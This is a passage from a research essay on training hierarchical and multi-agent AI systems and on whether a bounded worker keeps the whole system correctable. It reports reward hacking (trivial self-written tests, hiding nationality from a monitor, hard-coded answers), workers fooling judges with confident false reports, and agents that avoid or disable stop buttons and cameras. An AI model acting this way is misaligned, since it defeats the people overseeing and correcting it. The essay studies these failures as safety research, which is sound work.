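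Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, also trained only the manager. In their system, AgentFlow, the manager is a planner that chooses a subgoal and a tool at each turn. An executor runs the tool, a verifier decides whether the system has enough information, and a generator then writes the answer. All four modules start as the same 7-billion-parameter model. A judge model compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and every decision the planner made receives that reward.

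With an untrained planner, the system averaged 38.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing the planner with the much larger GPT-4o raised the average by 5.8 points, while training the small planner raised it by 17.2. Training the small planner instead to imitate GPT-4o's recorded decisions lowered the average by 19 points. Li and colleagues conclude that a planner has to learn while working with the other modules.

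Some of the gain may come from better general reasoning, since the planner trained on search and mathematics questions. The change in its choice of tools is more direct evidence that it adapted. On a set of medical questions, Google's share of its tool calls fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while Wikipedia's rose from zero to 59.8%.

### Training both levels

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, introduced M-GRPO, which trains a manager and a worker as two separate 30-billion-parameter models. The manager's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct formatting. The worker's reward is

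0.1 × format + 0.4 × manager's correctness + 0.5 × judge's score

where the judge is a language model that rates how well the worker did its subtask. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a worker that does excellent work for a manager that then gets the answer wrong earns 0.6. A worker that does useless work for a manager that succeeds anyway earns 0.5.

Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. Too much weight on the final answer makes the worker's reward depend on mistakes made elsewhere, while too much on the judge lets the worker improve its score without helping the manager. Their published ablations don't vary these weights.

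M-GRPO compares each worker's reward with the rewards of all the workers that helped on the same question, even though their subtasks may have differed. A worker with a hard subtask can therefore look worse than one with an easy subtask, even if both performed as well as possible.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use one 4-billion-parameter model for the manager and all its workers. They give every agent in an attempt the same credit, based mainly on the final answer, and don't judge subtasks. They argue that dividing credit in a more complex way could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. On WideSearch, the system scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for an untrained multi-agent version and 28.1% for a single agent trained for the task.

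LEAD-RL, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, introduced in November 2026, also uses one model for both roles and rewards only the final answer. But a judge labels each worker's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. A worker with a helpful report takes no blame if the attempt fails, and one with a harmful report gets no credit if it succeeds. Neutral reports share the result. In the example with four attempts, a helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58, and a harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of 1.73. (LEAD-RL then scales these numbers, partly to allow for the number of workers.)

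| System | Manager's reward | Worker's reward | Worker during training | Division of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Final result, plus temporary bonuses for starting workers and finishing subtasks | None at this stage | Frozen | Only the manager receives credit |
| AgentFlow | Correct final answer | None | Frozen | Every planning decision in an attempt gets the same credit |
| M-GRPO | Correct answer and format | Judge's score, manager's correctness and format | Learns, as a separate model | Managers compared with managers, workers with workers |
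| WideSeek-R1 | Mainly the correct final answer | Same as the manager's | Learns, sharing the manager's network | Every agent gets the same credit |
| LEAD-RL | Correct final answer | Same as the manager's, filtered by a judge | Learns, sharing the manager's network | The judge can cancel a worker's credit or blame |

Unlike HIRO and HAC, none of these systems trains its workers only on their subtasks. The three that train their workers all base the reward partly on the final answer, so the workers are not rewarded for their subtasks alone. A frozen worker gets no task reward while the manager trains, but its behaviour still reflects any rewards used in its earlier training.

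### A changing worker

The Kimi Team says it froze the workers because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result and because training both levels together can be unstable. A frozen worker responds to a given subtask in much the same way throughout training, so the manager can treat the worker's reports as part of the environment. HIRO's manager benefited in the same way from a frozen worker on Ant Gather. The Kimi Team did change the workers partway through, starting with small models for efficiency and switching to larger ones later.

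The systems that train both levels don't relabel old experience as HIRO and HAC do. They learn from recent attempts instead, which largely avoids the problem of out-of-date records. Hong and colleagues found that an earlier version of M-GRPO, which relied on older experience and didn't align the two models' training data, learned less well.

Two experiments compared frozen and learning workers. Hong and colleagues found that training both models worked better than training only the manager on three benchmarks, and that both arrangements worked better than a single agent. They reported the results as curves averaged over three rounds of testing. The two-model system used twice as many processors as the single agent.

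Wu and colleagues got a more complicated result on BrowseComp:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question, counting only the slowest parallel worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Manager only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both, with shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both, with LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

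Only LEAD-RL improved on the starting model, which already had supervised training on the task. The table has no error margins, so the 0.6-point difference between training only the manager and training both manager and worker with shared credit is too small to rank the two methods.

Joint training may therefore help only if the worker gets credit that reflects its own work. M-GRPO is consistent with this, because half of its worker's reward comes from a judge that evaluates the subtask. But Hong and colleagues didn't test a version without the judge, and their models started with much less training, which left more room for improvement.

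Developers may also replace a frozen worker after training. Wu and colleagues point out that if developers use the updated model as both manager and worker, the manager has to work with workers it never trained with. This matters for safety too, because the new workers would have learned from the manager's task reward.

### Impossible subtasks and good plans that fail

A language-model manager can set a subtask that its workers can't do, such as finding a document that isn't online. Early in training, Kimi's r_finish rewards the manager for subtasks that get finished, which plays a similar role to HAC's subgoal tests.

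This reward has the same weakness as other rewards for reachable subgoals, because easy subtasks are the safest way to earn it. Suppose λ₂ is 0.2. A manager whose workers finish three of four useful subtasks gets 0.15, while one that sets four trivial subtasks gets 0.2. The useful subtasks are the better choice if they raise the expected score for the final result by more than 0.05. Once λ₂ reaches zero, trivial subtasks have no advantage, but the manager also has no separate penalty for impossible subtasks. It then learns to avoid impossible subtasks only if they make the final result worse, as in the other four systems.

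The final result is also a noisy measure of a plan's quality. Suppose a good plan leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and a poor plan 30% of the time, because the workers often make mistakes. If the manager tries each plan equally often, 45% of attempts succeed. With GRPO, a success gets an advantage of about 1.11 and a failure about −0.90. The good plan averages +0.30, so the manager can learn to prefer it, but in the 40% of its attempts that fail, training pushes the manager away from it.

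LEAD-RL's judge doesn't help with this. It can keep a good worker from being penalized for a bad manager's mistakes, but the manager always receives the full credit or blame for the final answer. In the earlier example, a manager that set the right subtask gets −0.58 if its worker returns the wrong name.

Other methods give the manager more specific feedback. *COLLATOR* (2026) changes one part of a plan at a time, such as a worker's role, and runs the altered plan to see how much difference that part made. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points on three benchmarks and reduced the text the workers generated by 10% to 32%, but it required extra runs during training. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) bases part of the manager's reward on whether it calls the right specialists, regardless of the final answer. This requires training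 data listing the right specialists for each case. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) combines feedback on each subgoal with the final result.

### Deciding whether a worker did its subtask

HIRO and HAC can both check whether the low-level policy reached a subgoal by measuring the distance between the subgoal and the resulting state. If a language model manager tells a worker to find out who designed a bridge, no such distance exists between the instruction and the worker's report, so a developer who wants to reward the worker for completing the subtask needs a judge or an automatic check.

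A manager of language models also has less information than HIRO's manager, which observes the ant's position directly and so can detect a missed subgoal. The language-model manager sees mainly what its workers report, and a worker that found nothing can still write a confident report containing a plausible name. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the judge labelled between 10% and 14% of reports harmful, usually because they made a confident and misleading claim.

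Training against a judge can encourage such reports if they earn high scores. In M-GRPO, assuming again that scores run from 0 to 1, a well-formatted report that completely fools the judge earns an extra 0.5, more than the 0.4 the worker gets when the manager answers correctly.

LEAD-RL makes the judge harder to fool. The judge reads the worker's report, excerpts from its search results, and the correct answer. It treats an unsupported guess as neutral even if the guess is right. If its confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the label becomes neutral. The judge also can't turn a failed attempt into positive credit, so the most a worker can gain from a false "helpful" label is to avoid blame.

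A worker can still get credit without being useful. Under its instructions, the judge labels a cautious report of a failed search as neutral, and a neutral report in a successful attempt gets full credit. A worker that hedges every report would therefore avoid the harmful label and get credit for successes that other agents produced. Crediting neutral reports is probably better than rewarding confident errors, but it gives the worker little reason to state a firm conclusion when the evidence is good.

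The rise in helpful reports under LEAD-RL is weak evidence that the reports improved, because the labels follow the same rubric that the workers trained on. The higher accuracy is better evidence, since a correct final answer is harder to fake. The drop in steps is also consistent with the manager having less bad information to correct, although Wu and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

Developers can avoid judging the subtask by freezing the manager and training the worker on the manager's success. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search worker whose reward is the frozen model's accuracy using the worker's documents, minus its accuracy using documents from a basic search. If the frozen model answers correctly only with the worker's documents, the worker earns 1. The worker earns nothing for persuading a judge that its search was thorough, but its reward now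 comes entirely from the wider task.

### Subgoals inside one model

Some recent work uses subgoals without a separate worker. In *HiPER* (2026), a single language model decides at each step whether to change its subgoal, then writes the subgoal and the next action. Developers can still assign credit to each of these three decisions separately, but they can't freeze the worker while training the manager.

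*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) moves the subgoals inside a small puzzle-solving network, where they aren't written in words. A slow part of the network produces a direction, as in FeUdal Networks, and a faster part, the "worker", gets a training signal for moving its internal state in that direction. Because the worker doesn't act on the world, Chadha studies how long the network should keep a direction while it computes an answer.

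With a new direction at every step, the training loss was 1.674, worse than the 1.640 without any subgoals. Keeping each direction for three steps lowered it to 1.544, but the average over five runs with that setting was 1.595. The standard deviation between those runs was 0.045, about as large as the average improvement over the network without subgoals. The signal for following the direction also had to be weak, since doubling its best weight removed almost all of the benefit.

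## Does a bounded worker make a bounded system?

A policy that earns its reward at the end of a long task has a reason to resist correction. If a person stops it halfway or gives it another goal, it loses the reward it was working towards. A bounded worker seems to have less to lose, which suggests a hopeful argument for hierarchy:

1. The worker earns reward only for reaching the current subgoal.
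2. It therefore learns to pursue nothing beyond that subgoal.
3. Training it together with a manager doesn't change this.
4. The whole system therefore has weaker reasons to resist correction than a single policy trained on the long task.

Premise 1 is true of HIRO's worker and of HAC's bottom level. The other three are harder to defend.

### When a worker learns the wrong goal

Rewarding a policy for something doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to pursue it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that act competently in a new situation but appear to pursue a different goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to get to a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and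 ran to the end. Running right had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

A policy can also learn to pursue a means for its own sake. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

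HIRO's worker could go wrong in a similar way, because it observes the target of the whole task as well as its subgoal. Once the manager is good at the task, nearly all its subgoals lie on the route to the target, so a worker that followed this route and disregarded the subgoals would earn almost the same reward. If a person tried to correct this worker by replacing its subgoal with "go back to the start", it would keep walking to the target, even though all its past rewards were for reaching subgoals.

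How likely this is depends on how varied the worker's subgoals are. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and could then find them anywhere. A worker's subgoals vary much more than the original coin did, especially early in training. But HIRO's buffer discards old transitions, so it eventually loses that early variety. Adding a small share of random subgoals might help, although relabeling with random subgoals held back HIRO's later performance.

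*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different remedy, which is to train a policy to minimise its largest regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible reward in its worst situation. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so a policy can score close to the maximum and still pursue the wrong goal in rare situations. The paper proves that this can't happen if the policy's largest regret is close enough to the minimum. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. A worker trained this way would practise most on the subgoals it handles worst, including some that its manager never sets.

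### Selecting whole systems by task score

Premise 2 can also fail because developers choose systems by task score, and when they keep a high-scoring system, they keep its worker too. If that worker happens to help with later subgoals, the choice favours this behaviour even though the worker's own reward doesn't.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection can have this effect. Their agent plays a repeated game in which its reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

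| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should learn only from the current reward and therefore defect.

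With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents did not learn to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but in large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that has recently been cooperating tends to have a higher reward when the algorithm compares agents, so the algorithm is more likely to copy it.

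A discount factor of 0 sometimes failed even without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation came right after cooperating and earned 0, while most of its defection came right after defecting and earned −0.5. Its value estimates therefore mixed the effect of the current move with that of the previous one. HIRO's worker is less likely to have this problem because it observes the results of its earlier actions, whereas the game gave the agent no observations.

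HIRO's 2018 results involved mild selection, since Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy from about 200 tests in each run. Choosing once at the end is much weaker selection than population-based training, which selects repeatedly and keeps training the winners. But if a developer used population-based training on a whole hierarchy and ranked systems by task score, the conditions would be close to those in the game.

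As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the agents through copies of the environment, so that each agent's cooperation benefited the next one. This mostly worked in the game, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting. The rotation didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also made users' interests change faster and further. In a hierarchy, a developer could instead select workers by how well they reach subgoals and use the task score only to select managers.

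### A corridor with a stop button

Whether premise 3 holds depends on the design. If HIRO's buffer stores the new subgoal when the subgoal changes, the worker can gain by influencing which subgoal the manager sets next. HIRO's manager also determines what the worker practises, and can steer the worker with subgoals it can't reach. In FeUdal Networks, HAAR and the language-model systems that train their workers, the worker's reward also depends on the overall task. HAC's bottom level is the most likely to satisfy premise 3.

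Suppose a worker satisfies the first three premises. A thought experiment shows why premise 4 still doesn't follow.

An ant has to reach a target at the end of a corridor. Halfway along, a person stands beside a stop button and presses it on half of the ant's trips, which holds the ant still for the rest of the episode. The ant can avoid the person by taking a side passage. The direct route takes four subgoals, the side passage takes six, and an episode has time for 20. The manager's reward is −1 per subgoal until the ant arrives.

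On the direct route, the manager earns −4 if the person leaves the button alone and −20 if they press it, for an average of −12. On the side passage, it always earns −6. A manager that learns from these rewards will send the ant through the side passage, and the person will never press the button.

The worker walks to one nearby position after another, and its reward formula is the same in both passages. The system avoids the button only because of the subgoals the manager chooses.

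A single policy with the same task reward would also prefer the side passage, so the hierarchy doesn't weaken that incentive. The hierarchy may even help the system act on the incentive, because an agent has to discover the side passage before it can learn to prefer it, and most of HIRO's advantage over flat agents in the 2019 experiments came from better exploration.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a similar test for ordinary reinforcement learning agents. A person can interrupt the agent, but the agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, and it earns the most reward by doing so.

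The same work points out that an agent may also try to get itself turned off. If shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent that expects negative rewards benefits from it. This could easily happen with HIRO and HAC, whose goal-reaching rewards are never positive. If the button in the corridor ended the episode instead of freezing the ant, the manager would receive −2 when the person pressed it and −4 otherwise. The direct route would then average −3, and the manager would prefer the route with the button.

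Even a bounded worker can have an incentive to avoid interruption. Suppose a HIRO worker is 4 units from its subgoal and walks 1 unit per step. Its rewards over a ten-step segment total −6 if it walks freely and −40 if the button freezes it at the start. If it can see the person, it could learn to swerve around them just to reach its current subgoal.

### Reading and replacing subgoals

A defender of the hopeful argument could reply that the hierarchy makes the manager's plan visible. HIRO's and HAC's subgoals are states, so a person can read them. In the corridor example, a person reading the log would see a series of subgoals in the side passage and could forbid subgoals there. A single policy that outputs only torques is harder to inspect.

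This advantage has limits. The log shows where the manager is sending the ant but not why, so a detour to avoid the person looks the same as a detour to avoid a hole in the floor. The ant also doesn't always go to the subgoal, since HIRO's manager may use distant subgoals only to set a direction. Someone reading the log would need to check the ant's path as well.

The manager can also adapt to the restriction. If the person always leaves after a while, the manager could wait by setting three subgoals at the ant's current position, and then use the corridor. It would earn −7, which is still better than −12, and every subgoal would be in a permitted place.

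Another reply is that a person can bypass the manager and give the worker a new subgoal directly. If training treats each subgoal as permanent, the worker's value estimates don't depend on whether someone will replace the subgoal, so training gives the worker no reason to prevent the replacement. HIRO's worker also gets plenty of practice at switching subgoals, because it receives a new one after every segment. Unless it has learned the wrong goal, it should follow the person's new subgoal.

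This is the strongest part of the hopeful argument, but it applies only to the worker. If people often replace subgoals in the main corridor, trips through it will take longer, so the manager can learn to use the side passage.

### What safe interruption requires

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep a learning agent from adapting to interruptions in this way. It defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted during training, it learns to act as if it will not be interrupted again, and so neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

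They give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it can earn 1 per step, but a person may force it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the person intervenes at least half the time, moving is worth at most

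1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

The agent now gets more reward by staying in the first state, where the person never intervenes. The manager in the corridor faces the same kind of choice.

Q-learning avoids this problem because its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. The person can force the poor action as often as they like without lowering the estimate for the good one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the number of states is finite, the agent keeps exploring every option, and the chance that an interruption takes effect rises only gradually toward certainty. Sarsa, a similar algorithm that uses the action the agent takes next, isn't safely interruptible without modification.

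A worker that treats its subgoal as permanent estimates values as if no one will change that subgoal, much as Q-learning estimates them as if no one will interrupt. But Orseau and Armstrong's result is about an agent that learns the whole task. In a hierarchy, that agent is the manager, and the worker's training does not make the manager safely interruptible.

The result also depends on how the interruption works. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions replace the agent's actions, as if the agent had chosen to do something else. A button that holds the ant still whatever its joints do is part of the environment, so Q-learning would learn to avoid it like any other obstacle. The proof applies only to values stored in a table, not to neural networks trained from a limited buffer.

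Making each part safely interruptible may not be enough for the whole system. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty, because this keeps Adam from slowing them both down. Adam can still use the brake, but he is now afraid to. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this could happen even if each car's algorithm were safely interruptible on its own.

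They show that agents that learn only about their own actions can fail to be safely interruptible as a group, even in very simple games. If the agents can detect interruptions, deleting the affected experience solves the problem in their setting. In the corridor, the manager would then learn only from trips on which the person did not press the button, so it would value the direct route at −4 and choose it over the side passage.

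Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted experience can introduce its own bias. If the person presses the button only when the ant is about to break a vase, deleting those trips would also delete the evidence that the route is dangerous.

HIRO's and HAC's relabeling might have a similar effect by accident. Suppose the button sets the ant's torques to zero, and nothing the ant observes shows that someone has pressed it. HIRO would search for a subgoal that makes the current worker produce zero torques, and might choose "stay here". The manager would then learn that staying in the corridor wastes time, not that walking through it is risky. If the button instead held the ant still while the worker kept trying to walk, the original subgoal would still fit the recorded torques, and the manager would learn to avoid the corridor.

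HAC would replace the missed subgoal with the place where the ant stopped, so only subgoal tests would record the interruptions as failures. With tests on 30% of subgoals and a press on half the trips, about 23% of the records for a subgoal just past the person would be penalties (0.15 out of 0.65). The size of the penalty would determine whether the manager avoided the corridor. These predictions follow from the relabeling rules, and nobody appears to have tested them.

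### MONA limits the whole agent's horizon

The corridor suggests that a designer should limit the part of the system that plans ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this for a whole agent. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the value of all later rewards. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

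If the corridor's manager learned this way, the −20 after a press would not affect how it chose earlier subgoals. An overseer would probably give less approval to a subgoal in the side passage, since that route is longer. The manager would then take the direct route, and the person would sometimes stop it. But if the overseer mistakenly approved of the side passage, the manager would learn to use it.

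Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking that takes more than one step. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the main tests.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Over ten training runs per method, MONA's agents earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

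In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to make a decision. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its penalties from a monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the application. MONA's agent got about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

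The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to the stop button. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates for the first two rows below from the original team's released data, and added a pilot test of his own:

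| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best pilot run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ordinary agent therefore learned to disable the device that would have ended its episode. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with a policy that always cheated, and the policy unlearned the cheating. When they let the agent take more future steps into account, cheating became more likely.

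In the first MONA row, the approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. His best run never cheated, but it also rarely did the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most settings only once. Heath's pilot appears to be the only published follow-up test of MONA.

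The approval also has to be independent of what happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

A bounded worker isn't enough to make a bounded system. Like a MONA agent, HIRO's worker has a short-term reward and gets its long-term direction from elsewhere. But that direction comes from a manager that learns from outcomes, so the system can discover strategies that no person would approve of. In MONA, the long-term direction is supposed to come from a person's judgement.

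An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. The agent may still cheat by accident if a step that looks good in the short term makes cheating possible later. It can also cheat within a single step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. The problem has since become more pressing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent hard-coding, since Farquhar and colleagues give it as an example of cheating in a single step.

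### Measuring resistance in a hierarchy

No experiment seems to have directly measured whether a hierarchical agent resists interruption or a change of goal. Nachum et al. and Levy et al. measured how well and how quickly their systems learned tasks. The research on interruption and on MONA used agents that were not split into a manager and a worker.

The corridor would make a reasonable first test. One could train HIRO, HAC and a flat agent with nobody pressing the button until all three reached the target equally often, then continue training with a person who sometimes pressed it. The share of trips through the side passage would show how strongly each system had learned to avoid interruption. Repeating the test with a button that sets the torques to zero would show whether relabeling makes a difference.

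A separate test could replace the worker's subgoal partway through a segment with one that leads back to the start. If the worker kept going towards the original target, it would have learned the wrong goal. If it turned round every time but the manager still learned to avoid the person, the system as a whole would not be easy to correct, even though the worker was.
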